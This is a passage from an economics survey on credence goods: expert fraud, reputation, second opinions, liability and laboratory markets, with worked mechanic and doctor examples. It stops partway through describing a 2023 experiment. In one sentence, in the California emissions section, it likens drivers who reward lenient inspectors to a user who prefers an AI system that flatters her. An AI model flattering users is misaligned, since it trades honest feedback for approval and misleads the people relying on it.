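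Darby and Karni had argued that a garage with idle hours is tempted to do unnecessary work. Since it has already paid for the time, even a low price makes an unnecessary repair profitable, and it will be honest only if it charges nothing for repairs. In the model, competition pushes prices to zero whenever there are more experts than customers need. Real garages keep charging on quiet days, so this part of the result is hard to rely on. Dulleck and Kerschbamer half-seriously advise readers to choose an expert with a long queue.

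Emons thinks that the market works fairly well for plumbing, carpentry and bicycle repair, but cites no study of those trades. He does cite a counterexample, in which employees of Sears auto centers in the United States recommended unnecessary repairs in 90 percent of tests. The model shows that the market can keep experts honest, but not how often it does.

Equal mark-ups work only if customers can see the treatment. Emons considers this realistic for dentists, whose patients feel the drilling, but not for a mechanic who has the car all day while its owner is at work. Customers must also know the expert's costs, which Dulleck and Kerschbamer concede is "obviously a very strong assumption". A driver who doesn't know what the garage pays for a radiator cannot infer the garage's incentives from prices of $125 and $385.

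Even informed customers may resist such prices. Most people would object to paying as large a mark-up on a fuse as on an engine, and Dulleck and Kerschbamer expect them to punish the garage with "malicious gossip". Prices designed to keep the garage honest would then damage its reputation.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer trace the fraud that survives competition to fixed prices. In their model, if customers can see the treatment and prices can adjust, sellers compete by offering mark-ups that give them no reason to cheat. Darby and Karni's kind of fraud can persist only if something stops prices from adjusting, such as regulation or customers' dislike of expensive fuses.

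Differences between customers can cause fraud even when prices are flexible. Suppose a monopolist can offer several price lists, and some customers are more likely than others to have a serious problem. He makes the most money by selling honest diagnosis at a high mark-up to low-risk customers, and selling the expensive treatment at a bargain price to high-risk customers without really examining them. Low-risk customers don't take the bargain because they probably don't need the expensive treatment. Some high-risk customers get the treatment without needing it.

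Equal mark-ups work better than liability when nobody sees the result, but they only remove a reason to cheat. An expert who earns the same whether or not he cheats is indifferent, and the models assume that an indifferent expert does the right thing. Slight guilt about cheating would justify this assumption if diagnosis took no effort. But if diagnosis takes effort that nobody can observe, equal mark-ups pay the expert the same for a careful diagnosis as for a guess.

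Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2009) point out in *Experts vs. discounters* that the main models avoid the problem of unseen diagnostic effort by assuming that diagnosis takes no effort or that customers can observe the effort and pay for it. Pesendorfer and Wolinsky, in *Second Opinions and Price Competition Inefficiency in the Market for Expert Advice*, study the harder case, where customers can't see the effort but another expert's diagnosis helps them judge how careful the first expert was.

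*Verifiability and Fraud in a Dynamic Credence Goods Market* (Hu and Lin, 2018) models a market in which the cheap treatment relieves the symptoms of a serious problem without curing it, so the product is more likely to break down again. With equal mark-ups, the expert earns the same today from either treatment, but the cheap one brings more business later. Hu and Lin find that honest treatment therefore cannot be an equilibrium, even though the customer sees everything the expert does.

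Even when the customer can see neither the treatment nor the result, the expert has nothing to gain from choosing the wrong treatment if both cost him the same and he charges one price for either. Emons found something similar in a later model of a single expert whose capacity customers can observe. Once the expert has committed enough hours to treat everyone properly, further work costs him nothing, so he has no reason to skimp. If customers can observe neither his work nor his capacity, no trade takes place.

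### Paying for another diagnosis

In the models so far, the customer stays with the expert who diagnosed her. *Honesty in a Model of Strategic Information Transmission* (Pitchik and Schotter, 1987) lets her refuse his recommendation. In equilibrium, the expert sometimes lies and the customer sometimes refuses, both at random.

Suppose, in Dulleck and Kerschbamer's version of this model, that regulation fixes the prices at 4 and 6, costs are the same as before, and another diagnosis costs one-third of a point. The expert must solve the problem, but the customer cannot see which treatment he uses, so the expert can cheat only by charging 6 for a minor problem. In one equilibrium, experts tell half of the customers with minor problems that their problem is serious. Customers who are told their problem is serious accept a third of the time and otherwise go to another expert, whose recommendation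 they always accept.

Neither side can do better by acting differently. When a customer has a minor problem, an expert earns 2 for certain by telling the truth, or 4 by lying if the customer accepts. One in four of these customers has already been to another expert and will accept anything. The others accept a third of the time. Half of all these customers therefore accept, so lying also earns 2 on average.

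A diagnosis of a serious problem is false one time in three. When it is false, another expert will tell the customer the truth half the time, which saves her 2 points. Another visit therefore gives her a one in six chance of saving 2 points. Her expected saving is a third of a point, exactly what the visit costs.

In this equilibrium, half of all customers pay for a second diagnosis, and a quarter of first diagnoses are still lies. The same prices allow another equilibrium in which experts lie to only a third of customers with minor problems, so the model does not determine how much fraud there will be. As in Chiu and Karni's model, second opinions cannot eliminate fraud, because nobody would pay to check an expert who never lied.

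The example relies on fixed prices. *Competition in a Market for Informed Experts' Services* (Wolinsky 1991, published as an article in 1993) shows what can happen when experts set their own. Suppose again that the expert must solve the problem and that the customer cannot see the treatment. Competition has pushed the single price for all problems down to the average cost of 4, and a diagnosis costs 1, so each customer pays 5 in total.

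Now a specialist offers to fix minor problems for 2.5 and prices the expensive treatment so high that nobody would buy it. Customers can trust his diagnosis, because calling a minor problem serious would only send them elsewhere, and liability prevents him from using the cheap treatment on a serious one. A customer who tries him first pays 1 for the diagnosis. Half the time she then pays him 2.5, and half the time she goes on to an ordinary expert and pays another 5. Her expected total is 4.75, so everyone tries the specialist first.

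The ordinary experts are left with only serious problems, which cost 6 to treat, so they have to raise their price to 6. Competition among specialists lowers theirs to 2. Customers get honest treatment but now pay 5.5 on average, 0.5 more than before anyone specialized, because half of them need two diagnoses. In this example, specialists emerge whenever a diagnosis costs less than 2. Wolinsky's real-world example is the small backyard garage that does minor repairs and leaves the rest to certified dealers.

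Wolinsky's *Competition in Markets for Credence Goods*, a later paper, studies customers who collect several opinions. Some fraud survives despite intense competition, and the less expensive services sell for more than they cost to provide. This mark-up might be necessary to keep experts honest, like the mark-up of 2 on minor problems in the fixed-price example, because an expert who earned nothing by telling the truth would have no reason not to lie.

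*Search in Credence Goods Markets* (Liu and Moriya, 2025) shows how honesty can survive without specialists. In the model, patients also care about a doctor's manner, so they may keep looking for one who suits them and sometimes discover a lie by accident. If visits cost little and the gain from lying is small enough, the risk of being caught keeps every doctor honest. An online platform that filters out poor matches can therefore make fraud easier, because patients are more likely to stay with the first doctor they meet.

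Customers can use second opinions only if they can afford them, so these models do not apply to a gearbox that each mechanic has to take apart. The models also may not apply when the result is never seen, even though the customer gets the second opinion before treatment begins, because all the worked examples here, and Liu and Moriya's model, assume liability. Under liability, if two experts disagree, the customer can safely choose the one who recommends the cheap treatment, because that expert has to make it work at that price.

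Without liability, the cheaper recommendation might be undertreatment, and a client who never sees the result will never learn which expert was right. For example, a client whose two advisers recommend different pension plans cannot tell which adviser to believe. Without liability, Wolinsky's specialists could also undertreat clients by selling everyone the cheap treatment.

Where diagnosis is expensive or unreliable, Wolinsky instead expects customers to pay after the work is done and reputation to discipline the expert. Second opinions work least well in these cases, so customers must rely on reputation, which itself depends on evidence of what the expert has done.

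## Records that reward the wrong behaviour, 1998 to 2022

Customers often know something about an expert's past work even when they can't tell whether it was right. A driver may know that a garage passed her neighbor's car at its last inspection, or that it has replaced three engines this month. The garage then has a reason to do whatever looks good to people with only that information, which is sometimes the wrong thing to do.

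### Emission tests in California

In the early 1990s, drivers in most of California needed an emission certificate every two years and could generally get one only if the car passed an inspection. Private garages inspected the cars and also sold repairs for those that failed. More than nine in ten owners of failed cars had them retested at the same garage, usually on the same day. Darby and Karni's argument suggests that garages would fail too many cars.

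Private garages failed too few cars in emissions inspections. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, summarizes his 1998 comparison of these inspections with tests by state officials on cars picked at random on the roadside. Among similar cars, about 40 percent failed the officials' tests, but only about 20 percent failed at private garages. Inspectors could pass more cars by warming up the engine before measuring the exhaust, or by checking the equipment under the hood less strictly. The one exception was newer cars at dealers, where a warranty paid for emission repairs. Those cars were as likely to fail as in the officials' tests, which suggests that inspectors elsewhere were saving their customers money.

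Hubbard later studied what the garages gained from this by following individual cars in Fresno from one inspection to the next. He found that drivers were 30 percent more likely to return to a garage that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Garages with high failure rates also lost business from other drivers, although nobody published those rates, so drivers were probably hearing about them from each other. In the long run, failing one more car a month cost a garage about $98 in monthly inspection revenue and $47 in profit.

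Hubbard checked two other explanations for the switching and found support for neither. A failed test could have taught drivers that they had a dirty car and needed a different kind of garage, but the pattern of switching did not fit this. Drivers might also have expected rough treatment if they came back, but garages were no harder on returning customers who had failed before.

Reputation worked well for drivers, because garages gave up repair fees to keep them as customers, but badly for regulators, who wanted test results to depend on actual emissions. Drivers could see whether they had passed and had little reason to care whether they should have, much as a user may prefer an AI system that flatters her. Hubbard attributes the strength of garages' incentive to pass cars in Fresno to how easily drivers could switch garages and to their doubts about every garage, including the one they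 chose. He expects weaker incentives in health care, where changing doctors is harder and patients are less suspicious.

Competition appears to make inspection stations more lenient. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million emission tests and found that stations with more competitors passed more cars. Those stations were also more likely to lose the customers they failed.

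### An honest mechanic who is afraid to replace engines

The Californian garages pleased their customers at the public's expense. Ely and Välimäki's *Bad Reputation* (2003) models a market in which the mechanic wants exactly what his customers want, but his concern for his reputation still eliminates all the gains from trade.

In their model, every car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Each driver visits once. She knows which repairs earlier drivers received, but not what their cars needed or how the repairs turned out. Suppose her payoff is 1 from the right repair, -3 from the wrong one, and 0 from staying away. A good mechanic has the same payoffs as his customer, while a bad mechanic always replaces the engine.

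If drivers were certain that the mechanic was good, they would all hire him and he would always make the right repair. Now suppose they think there is a 20 percent chance that he is bad. The right repair is worth 1 to a driver and the wrong one −3. A bad mechanic is right half the time, so hiring one is worth (1 − 3)/2, or −1, on average. If good mechanics are honest and *p* is the chance that this one is bad, hiring him is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, which is 0.6 when *p* is 20 percent. Drivers will therefore hire him only while *p* is at most one half.

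A bad mechanic always replaces the engine, while an honest one does so half the time. By Bayes' rule, each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad.

| Engines replaced in a row | Odds, bad to good | Chance that he is bad | Worth hiring if good mechanics are honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 0.33 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 | Only just |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 0.67 | No |

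A single tune-up, on the other hand, proves that he is good, because a bad mechanic never does one.

A good mechanic who has replaced two engines in a row finds that a third car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he earns 1 today and nobody ever hires him again. If he does a useless tune-up instead, he loses 3 today but restores his reputation and earns 1 from every later customer. With a discount factor *d* of 0.9, those later customers are worth 9 to him, so the tune-up is worth 6 in total, compared with 1 for the honest repair. The tune-up is the better choice for him whenever *d* is above 0.8.

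The third driver can work out that a good mechanic in this position will give her a tune-up whatever her car needs. That is worth −1 to her, the same as going to a bad mechanic, so she stays away however much she trusts him. He then loses all his business after two engines instead of three, so he faces the same temptation with the second driver, who also stays away. The first driver does too, so the mechanic never gets a customer.

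The initial suspicion can be much smaller than 20 percent. If drivers thought only one mechanic in a thousand was bad, it would take ten engine replacements in a row to put them off. An honest mechanic would have a run like that about once in a thousand tries, but the reasoning still works backward from the tenth replacement to the first.

This example assumes that drivers always hire a mechanic who has proved that he is good. *Reputation in Markets* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, proves the result under that assumption and also states the more general theorem. Without the assumption, drivers may sometimes hire the mechanic, but his average payoff still falls toward zero as he becomes more patient. Patience makes a good mechanic more willing to sacrifice today's customer for tomorrow's, whereas it made sellers more honest in the models of Klein and Leffler and of Shapiro.

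A small doubt about a player's type helped the chain store in Kreps and Wilson's game, but it hurts the mechanic. He can prove his honesty only by refusing to replace engines for some customers who need new ones, and customers don't want to be refused a repair they need.

Economists had already found similar problems with advice. The MIT notes describe a 1990 model by Scharfstein and Stein in which a financial adviser wants to look smart. If asset A is much more likely than asset B to be the right purchase, an adviser who recommends B looks less capable, so she won't always report evidence for B. In a 2001 model by Stephen Morris, an adviser shares her client's interests but worries that he will mistake her for someone who always favors one option. If she cares enough about her later influence, her first piece of advice contains no information.

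### What would rescue the mechanic

*When is Reputation Bad?* (Ely, Fudenberg and Levine, 2008) identifies which features of the example matter. One is that customers can stay away, and when they do, the mechanic can't show later customers what he would have done. Another is that anything he could do to attract customers risks making him look bad, since even an honest mechanic has to replace some engines and each replacement counts against him.

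They then asked what happens if some mechanics are always honest, whatever the consequences for themselves. With the payoffs above, drivers will always hire if more than half of all mechanics are like this, because even if the rest behave as badly as possible, drivers are no worse off on average than if they hadn't hired. A smaller share may not be enough. If always-honest mechanics and bad ones are both rare, the market survives only if the honest ones vastly outnumber the bad ones. An ordinary good mechanic who has already replaced two engines is still tempted to give the third driver a tune-up, even if a few other mechanics are always honest.

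A mechanic can do better if he is able to give money away visibly. Suppose he can offer a gift so large that drivers would come even if he ignored what their cars needed. A bad mechanic in the model never gives money away, so one such gift can establish that he isn't bad, and drivers then hire him every time. The gift resembles the costly signs and carpets in Klein and Leffler's account, except that the customer gets the money.

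Ely and colleagues find that telling drivers how the repairs turned out does not solve the problem unless the information is perfectly accurate. In this version of the model, the car works only if the mechanic chose the right repair. Suppose that even a careful mechanic misdiagnoses 5 percent of cars. An honest mechanic then replaces an engine and sends home a working car 47.5 percent of the time, while a bad one does so 50 percent of the time. Each working car with a new engine therefore raises the odds that the mechanic is bad by about a twentieth. After 23 such cars in a row, drivers would stop coming, and the backward reasoning can start from there.

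Feedback would be even less useful in most real garages. A car still runs after an unnecessary engine replacement, so each new engine would double the odds that the mechanic is the kind who sells everyone an engine, just as if customers had no feedback. Customers would also see when a tune-up had failed, but even a failed tune-up proves that the mechanic isn't that kind, so it would improve his reputation while the customer paid for a useless repair.

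Liability would remove this temptation by ruling out useless tune-ups, but an honest mechanic could still lose his customers through bad luck. There is a one in eight chance that his first three cars all need new engines, and if customers started with a suspicion of 0.2, nobody would hire him after that.

*Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory* examines drivers who observe only recent periods. If they can look back a long way, the market still breaks down, partly because drivers stay away when they see that others have. If they can look back only a short way, they never learn enough to change their minds about any mechanic, so the record neither helps nor harms. No length in between lets them learn something useful without tempting the mechanic to cheat.

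Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when customers, like the mechanic, have long-run objectives. A driver who will need a mechanic for the next twenty years has a reason to try one today, because she will use what she learns. A tourist has less reason to, because only later customers would benefit. Deb, Pai and Mitchell, in *Bad Reputation in Relational Contracting*, study a lasting relationship in which an employer repeatedly decides whether to keep using an expert. The expert knows whether he can produce anything of value, and wants to stay on as long as possible either way. They find that even then, his reputational incentives can be too strong unless the two sides coordinate on extremely wasteful behavior.

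Ratings can cause the same problem even when no diagnosis is involved. In another example from Ely and colleagues, a teacher can teach well or badly and can run student evaluations honestly or rig them. Good teaching earns a good evaluation 90 percent of the time and bad teaching 10 percent, while a rigged evaluation is always good. If students have no doubts about the teacher, she teaches well and doesn't rig the evaluations. Once they suspect that she might be a bad teacher, she is tempted to rig them to avoid an unlucky result. A teacher who rigs her evaluations gains nothing by teaching well, so students who understand this avoid the class.

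### Whether people behave this way

The theory requires difficult reasoning from drivers, who must work back from events that will almost never happen. Grosskopf and Sarin (2010) tested a game close to Ely and Välimäki's in the laboratory, with long-lived players facing a series of short-lived ones. *Doing Bad to Look Good* (Soraperra, Suvorov and colleagues, 2019) reports that Grosskopf and Sarin found no significant effect of reputation, good or bad.

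Soraperra and colleagues suspected that the game was too complicated for players to see why doing harm might benefit them, so they ran a simpler experiment. The seller knew whether a buyer needed a major or a minor repair, while the buyer knew only that most people needed the minor one. The seller always earned more from a major repair, but the buyer did best with whichever repair she needed. A seller who gave a minor repair to a buyer who needed a major one therefore left both of them worse off, but looked less greedy.

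Embarrassment alone had almost no effect. Sellers made this harmful choice only 4 percent of the time when buyers could identify them and express disapproval. The figure rose to 34 percent when buyers could also share money with the seller afterward, which gave sellers a chance to be paid for looking honest.

This is good evidence that the mechanic would be tempted, but not that his business would collapse. The experiment did not include a long series of customers an expert could lose, and it did not test whether buyers would foresee the harm and stay away. Together with Grosskopf and Sarin's result, it suggests that the first step of the argument describes real people better than the later ones. An honest expert may well withhold an expensive remedy to look honest, but his customers are much less likely to foresee this so fully that they all stay away.

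Soraperra and colleagues also cite a 2017 study by Chung and Harbaugh, which similarly found that even unbiased advisers lied when listeners were unsure whether an adviser was biased.

### Learning from customers who refuse

Drivers in Ely and Välimäki's model accept whatever repair the mechanic chooses once they have hired him. Fong, Liu and Meng (2018), in *Trust Building in Credence Goods Markets*, let customers refuse, which can show them whether the recommendation was honest. A patient who has knee surgery and recovers will never know whether rest would have worked as well. If she refuses the operation, she can learn whether the surgeon was telling the truth by seeing whether the pain goes away or gets worse.

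In their model, a single expert sees one new customer after another. Each has a serious problem or a minor one, and the expert has one treatment, which cures both but costs more than curing a minor problem is worth. An honest expert recommends it only for serious problems. Customers tell each other what he recommended, whether they accepted, and how they felt afterward. If he is patient enough, he profits most by being honest and charging so much that customers are indifferent between accepting and refusing. Some refuse, and what they tell other customers about how they felt afterward keeps him honest.

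It is possible to calculate how many must refuse. Let *s* be the share of serious problems, *x* the chance that a customer refuses, and *m* the profit on a treatment, ignoring any small difference in cost between the two problems. When the expert lies about a minor problem, he earns *m* if the customer accepts, with probability 1 − *x*. With probability *x* she refuses, gets better and exposes him, and he loses all his future business. That business earns him *s*(1 − *x*)*m* per period on average, so he will be honest if

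*x* × *ds*(1 − *x*)*m*/(1 − *d*) ≥ (1 − *x*)*m*, or, rearranged, *x* ≥ (1 − *d*)/(*ds*).

If half of all problems are serious and *d* is 0.9, at least 22 percent of customers must refuse. At *d* = 0.99, 2 percent is enough. The profit *m* drops out, so a higher price does not by itself make him more honest.

This is an exception to the claim that reputation cannot discipline the seller of a credence good. Accepting treatment hides the evidence of whether it was needed, but a few customers who refuse can produce enough evidence to protect everyone else. Some of those who refuse have serious problems that go untreated, so the market approaches full efficiency as the expert becomes more patient but never reaches it. If he is too impatient, the best he can do is charge a low price and treat everyone. Customers then always accept, even though minor problems get unnecessary treatment and nobody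 believes his diagnosis.

When several experts compete, customers can check a diagnosis by getting a second opinion and don't have to leave a serious problem untreated. Fong and colleagues find that this can reduce waste, although every expert now lies occasionally, for the same reason as in the earlier models of second opinions.

This works less well when refusing treatment is dangerous. Patients can reasonably try rest for a sore knee, and Fong and colleagues cite a 2013 trial in which a common knee operation relieved many patients' symptoms no better than rest, exercise and painkillers. But few people would turn down chemotherapy to find out whether their doctor was lying. Fong and colleagues also describe Farid Fata, a Michigan cancer doctor who gave cancer drugs to more than 500 patients who did not need them. Many of those patients learned only after his arrest in 2013 that they had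 never needed treatment.

Trust can weaken the check, because patients who trust their doctor are more likely to follow the doctor's advice. A refusal is also informative only if its result appears soon and clearly enough for others to hear about it, which doesn't happen when a client turns down a pension plan.

### Reputations that sellers share

Refusing to buy doesn't help with label goods either. A shopper who leaves the organic carrots on the shelf learns nothing about how the farmer grew them. She may not be able to tell one farm from another, and may trust or distrust organic carrots in general. All the farms then share a reputation. If buyers know at least roughly how common fraud is among the farms, a farm that cheats may lower the price every farm gets, including its own.

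Krupka, Lyon and Mitra (2026), in *Credence Goods in Markets with Collective Reputation*, model a market of this kind and identify conditions under which no seller commits fraud. Even then, sellers may have trouble coordinating, because in some cases every equilibrium requires similar sellers to behave differently or to choose at random. Coordination is hardest when high-quality goods make up about half of the market and sellers have no signal of which half to join.

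As a rough illustration, suppose ten identical farms each decide at random whether to go organic. If the market has room for one organic farm and each farm goes organic with probability one in ten, exactly one does so about 39 percent of the time. If there is room for five and each goes organic with probability one in two, exactly five do so only about 25 percent of the time.

This affects when certification is worth paying for. Krupka and colleagues find that it may add little even when buyers care a great deal about how farmers grow their food, if the shared reputation already works well and the low-quality market is fairly small. It can help most when buyers care less, or when the market is split about evenly between high and low quality.

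## Laboratory markets for expert services, 2007 to 2025

Often only the mechanic knows what repairs a car needed, so outsiders find it hard to count unnecessary ones. In a laboratory market, researchers assign the problems and record every treatment and bill. They also control what customers see, so they can test whether sellers behave better when customers recognize them. The participants, mostly students, play sellers and customers for real money.

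### Buyers who learn the quality

In laboratory markets, reputation helps when buyers learn the quality of what they bought. Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2012), in *Competition fosters trust*, studied a game in which a buyer decides whether to trust a seller, who then decides whether to honor that trust. When sellers were anonymous, buyers rarely trusted them and sellers rarely honored the trust they received. When buyers could recognize sellers, efficiency quadrupled, but only to a third of the maximum. Showing buyers every seller's complete history brought no further improvement, but competition between recognizable sellers solved the trust problem almost completely.

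Huck, Ruchala and Tyran (2007), in *Pricing and Trust*, put 288 participants into groups of four buyers and four sellers for 30 rounds. Every buyer could see each seller's full record, with a green mark for each round of good quality and a red one for each round of bad. At a fixed price of 55 points, a seller earned 25 from a good product and 50 from a bad one. The buyer gained 30 from a good product and 5 from a bad one, compared with 20 if she bought a simple product of known quality instead.

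When buyers chose their own sellers, 90 percent took the risk of buying and 94 percent of the products they bought were good, compared with 51 and 73 percent when the computer assigned buyers to sellers. Sellers kept quality high until the last round or two, even though participants knew in advance which round would be the last. In theory, that knowledge should have destroyed trust from the start, as in the example of the retiring mechanic.

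### Customers who learn only some of the time

Dulleck and colleagues ran the credence goods game with 936 students. As in the earlier example, the treatments cost the seller 2 and 6, and a solved problem was worth 10 to the customer. Each group had four sellers and four customers, who played for 16 rounds. The researchers created 16 kinds of market by switching four features on or off: liability, verifiability, customers' ability to recognize sellers from earlier rounds, and their ability to choose among sellers.

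The game that Huck and colleagues studied is nearly a special case of the credence goods game, in which every problem is serious. The cheap treatment then always fails, so the customer always notices when the seller has cheated her. In the full credence goods game, the cheap treatment works for half of all customers, and a seller who always uses it will satisfy that half.

Customers who could recognize sellers saw only their own history with each one. Unless they could also choose their seller, the computer assigned one at random each round. A customer therefore met each seller about four times, and only about two of those visits involved a serious problem that could expose undertreatment, so she had very little evidence about any one seller.

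The table gives the main results in percent. Undertreatment is the share of serious problems that got the cheap treatment, overcharging is the share of properly treated minor problems that the seller billed as serious, and efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the market achieved.

| Rule | Sellers | Trade | Undertreatment | Overcharging | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
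| Neither | Anonymous | 45 | 53 | 88 | 18 |
| Neither | Recognizable | 63 | 56 | 62 | 27 |
| Neither | Anonymous, customers choose | 73 | 73 | 79 | 13 |
| Neither | Recognizable, customers choose | 85 | 64 | 62 | 14 |
| Verifiability | Anonymous | 50 | 60 | Impossible | 16 |
| Verifiability | Recognizable | 60 | 38 | Impossible | 30 |
| Liability | Anonymous | 82 | Impossible | 75 | 84 |
| Liability | Recognizable | 76 | Impossible | 70 | 72 |

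With neither liability nor verifiability, making sellers recognizable raised trade from 45 to 63 percent and cut overcharging from 88 to 62 percent. Undertreatment hardly changed, and efficiency rose too little to rule out chance. The extra trade raised sellers' average profits from 2.7 to 3.2. Customers earned an average of 0.75, less than half the 1.6 they would have earned by staying out of the market. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that customers may become too trusting when sellers can build a reputation.

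Reputation theory would suggest the opposite pattern. Undertreatment should have fallen, because customers could detect it, and overcharging should have stayed the same, because they could not detect it. One possible explanation is that customers always saw the bill, so sellers could please them by keeping it low. At average prices, a seller gave up about 2.5 points by billing a minor problem honestly and 4 points by giving a serious problem the expensive treatment instead of undertreating it.

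Under liability, recognizable sellers overcharged about as often as anonymous ones. Sellers solved every customer's problem, so customers could not tell from the result whether the bill was honest. Most customers were also willing to trade anyway, so sellers had little to gain from pleasing them.

Letting customers choose their seller, which had worked well for Huck and colleagues, did not help here. It increased trade, but mainly by driving down prices. With anonymous sellers and neither rule, the average accepted price for the expensive treatment fell from 7.3 to 5.7, below the cost of providing it, so a seller who treated a serious problem properly at that price lost money. That left none of the price premium that, in Klein and Leffler's account, gives sellers a reason to protect their reputation.

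It is unclear how much of reputation's failure was due to hidden cheating. Everybody knew that round 16 was the last, and if players are purely selfish, that alone makes reputation worthless in the markets without choice. Dulleck and colleagues think undetected cheating may be one reason reputation mattered less than it did for Huck and colleagues. The high quality in *Pricing and Trust*, where the last round was also known, supports this explanation, but the two experiments differ in other ways, including their payoffs and how much of a seller's record buyers could see.

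The experiment also doesn't show what happens when customers never see the result. Customers learned their earnings after every round, so one with an unsolved problem could work out that the seller had undertreated her. In the anonymous markets without liability, customers traded in 57 percent of rounds after a successful treatment but only 32 percent after being undertreated. A client waiting for her pension plan to pay out doesn't get this kind of feedback.

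Liability was much more effective than reputation, achieving 84 percent of the possible gains even when sellers were anonymous. Customers paid more under liability, an average of 7.8 instead of 7.1, but were still better off. However, no court can enforce liability as perfectly as the computer did by making undertreatment impossible.

### Why seeing the treatment did not help

Efficiency with verifiability was only 16 percent, about the same as with neither rule. Theory predicted that verifiability would work as well as liability because sellers would post prices of 6 and 10, which have equal mark-ups. Only about 4 percent of price lists had equal mark-ups, while about 95 percent rewarded undertreatment.

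The most common prices were 6 and 8. These looked fair because the seller and the customer would each gain 3 on average if the seller always supplied the right treatment. But they also gave the seller a reason to cheat, because his profit was 4 on the cheap treatment and only 2 on the expensive one.

Equal mark-ups didn't work well even when sellers posted them, so their rarity isn't the whole explanation. Sellers with equal mark-ups overtreated about 40 percent of customers with minor problems, although they gained nothing by it. Dulleck and colleagues think that some sellers disliked earning less than their customers. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, a seller earns 2 from either treatment, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 from the right treatment and 2 from the unnecessary expensive one. A seller who resents the customer's larger gain can overtreat her, which leaves them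 both with 2 and doesn't reduce his own earnings.

This undermines the assumption that experts won't cheat when they have nothing to gain from it. The sample is small because few sellers posted these prices, but the same motive explains why liability was more robust. Under liability alone, an unnecessary expensive treatment costs the seller 4 and leaves the customer no worse off than a false bill would, so even a spiteful seller has no reason to provide it.

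Dulleck and colleagues concluded that asking a mechanic to put the replaced part in the trunk could not be an effective remedy. They noted that, ironically, two of them had given this advice in their earlier survey. The experiment suggests that proof that a part was replaced does little to make sellers choose the right repair.

Verifiability may have reduced undertreatment more when combined with reputation. When sellers were recognizable, undertreatment fell from 60 to 38 percent, though this difference could be due to chance. When customers could also choose among the sellers, it was 36 percent, a clearer improvement. Overtreatment rose from 5 percent to 12 and 19 percent in the same two conditions. Sellers may have switched from cheating that customers could detect to cheating that they could not. But overtreatment also rose to 13 percent when customers chose among anonymous sellers, so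 reputation cannot be the whole cause.

### The sellers who never cheated

Some sellers were honest without any incentive. With anonymous sellers and neither rule, 27 percent supplied the right treatment in every round, while 29 percent always supplied the cheap one. With verifiability, the figures were 16 and 39 percent. The models of Kreps and Wilson and of Milgrom and Roberts rely on an honest minority like this one, which selfish sellers imitate.

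The test of honesty was fairly short, however. At the observed rate of trade, the average seller had about seven customers in 16 rounds, of whom three or four had serious problems. Some of the sellers who always supplied the right treatment might have supplied the wrong one if they had faced more temptation.

Students may also behave differently from professionals. Overtreatment was rare in most of these markets, but Balafoutas and Kerschbamer cite a 2014 laboratory study by Beck and colleagues in which professional car mechanics supplied unnecessary services significantly more often than other participants. The mechanics may have been following habits from their training, such as replacing a part when in doubt, so the difference doesn't prove that they were greedier.

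### Public histories and price competition

Customers in the 2011 experiment could not learn from one another. Mimra, Rasch and Waibel (2013) used the same game, without liability or verifiability, in *Price competition and reputation in credence goods markets* to test whether making sellers' histories public would help. In every market, customers could recognize sellers and choose among them. In half of the markets they saw only their own past dealings, and in the other half they saw everyone's, including whether each treatment had worked and what the seller had charged.

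The researchers also varied who set the prices. In some markets, sellers chose them. In others, the researchers fixed them at 4 and 8 for the first nine rounds and at 0 and 3 after that. At prices of 4 and 8, an honest seller earned 2 on every customer. The main experiment had 256 participants, and the table shows its results for the first nine rounds, in percent.

| Prices | Histories | Undertreatment | Overcharging |
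|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 4 and 8 | Private | 31 | 71 |
| Fixed at 4 and 8 | Public | 24 | 41 |
| Set by sellers | Private | 58 | 78 |
| Set by sellers | Public | 63 | 87 |

Fixing prices roughly halved undertreatment, regardless of which histories customers saw. When sellers could set their own prices, those who had undertreated a customer compensated by offering a discount. Their average asking price for the expensive treatment fell from 7.3 before they first undertreated someone to 6.0 afterward. Customers were more likely to return to a seller who had undertreated them than they were when prices were fixed.

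Public histories made much less difference to undertreatment. It fell slightly with fixed prices and rose slightly with free prices, but both changes could be due to chance. Mimra and colleagues think the results with free prices resemble Ely and Välimäki's bad reputation, but acknowledge that the mechanism is different. Their sellers were competing harder on price, whereas Ely and Välimäki's mechanic refuses to replace an engine in order to look honest.

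With fixed prices, public histories may have reduced overcharging. A customer who sees only her own bills cannot tell bad luck from fraud, but one who sees everyone's can spot a seller who bills nearly every customer for a serious problem when only half should have one. The evidence is weak, however. Three of the eight markets with public histories still had a lot of overcharging, and in a further test with prices of 3 and 7, which halved the honest profit, overcharging was about 70 percent with either kind of history.

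Undertreatment did not clearly increase in that further test, so a profit of 1 per customer seems to have been enough to keep many sellers from undertreating. When the fixed prices dropped to 0 and 3 for the last seven rounds, undertreatment rose to 87 percent. At a price of 3, a seller lost money on every serious problem he treated properly, so the increase may not be due to the approaching last round alone.

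Price competition weakened reputation in *Pricing and Trust* as well. When buyers could choose their sellers, 94 percent of products were good at the fixed price but only 80 percent when sellers set their own prices. With free prices, buyers chose the cheapest seller in 85 percent of purchases and the seller with the best record in only 58 percent. Huck, Lünser and Tyran (2016) conclude in *Price competition and reputation in markets for experience goods* that buyers pay too little attention to reputation. So a good record may do little for a seller even when every buyer can see it. Buyers in this experiment still did better with free prices, because they saved more through lower prices than they lost through lower quality.

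### Experts who can be wrong

Sellers in all these experiments knew exactly what each customer needed. In *Serving Consumers in an Uncertain World* (2023), Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues gave some sellers an imperfect diagnosis. In their experiment, 576 students played 24 rounds of a game in which 40 percent of problems were serious. The diagnosis was always right in one group and right 70 percent of the time in another, while sellers in a third group decided how much accuracy to buy. A seller whose cheap treatment failed had to pay the customer 50 points in compensation, a third of the value of a solved problem.

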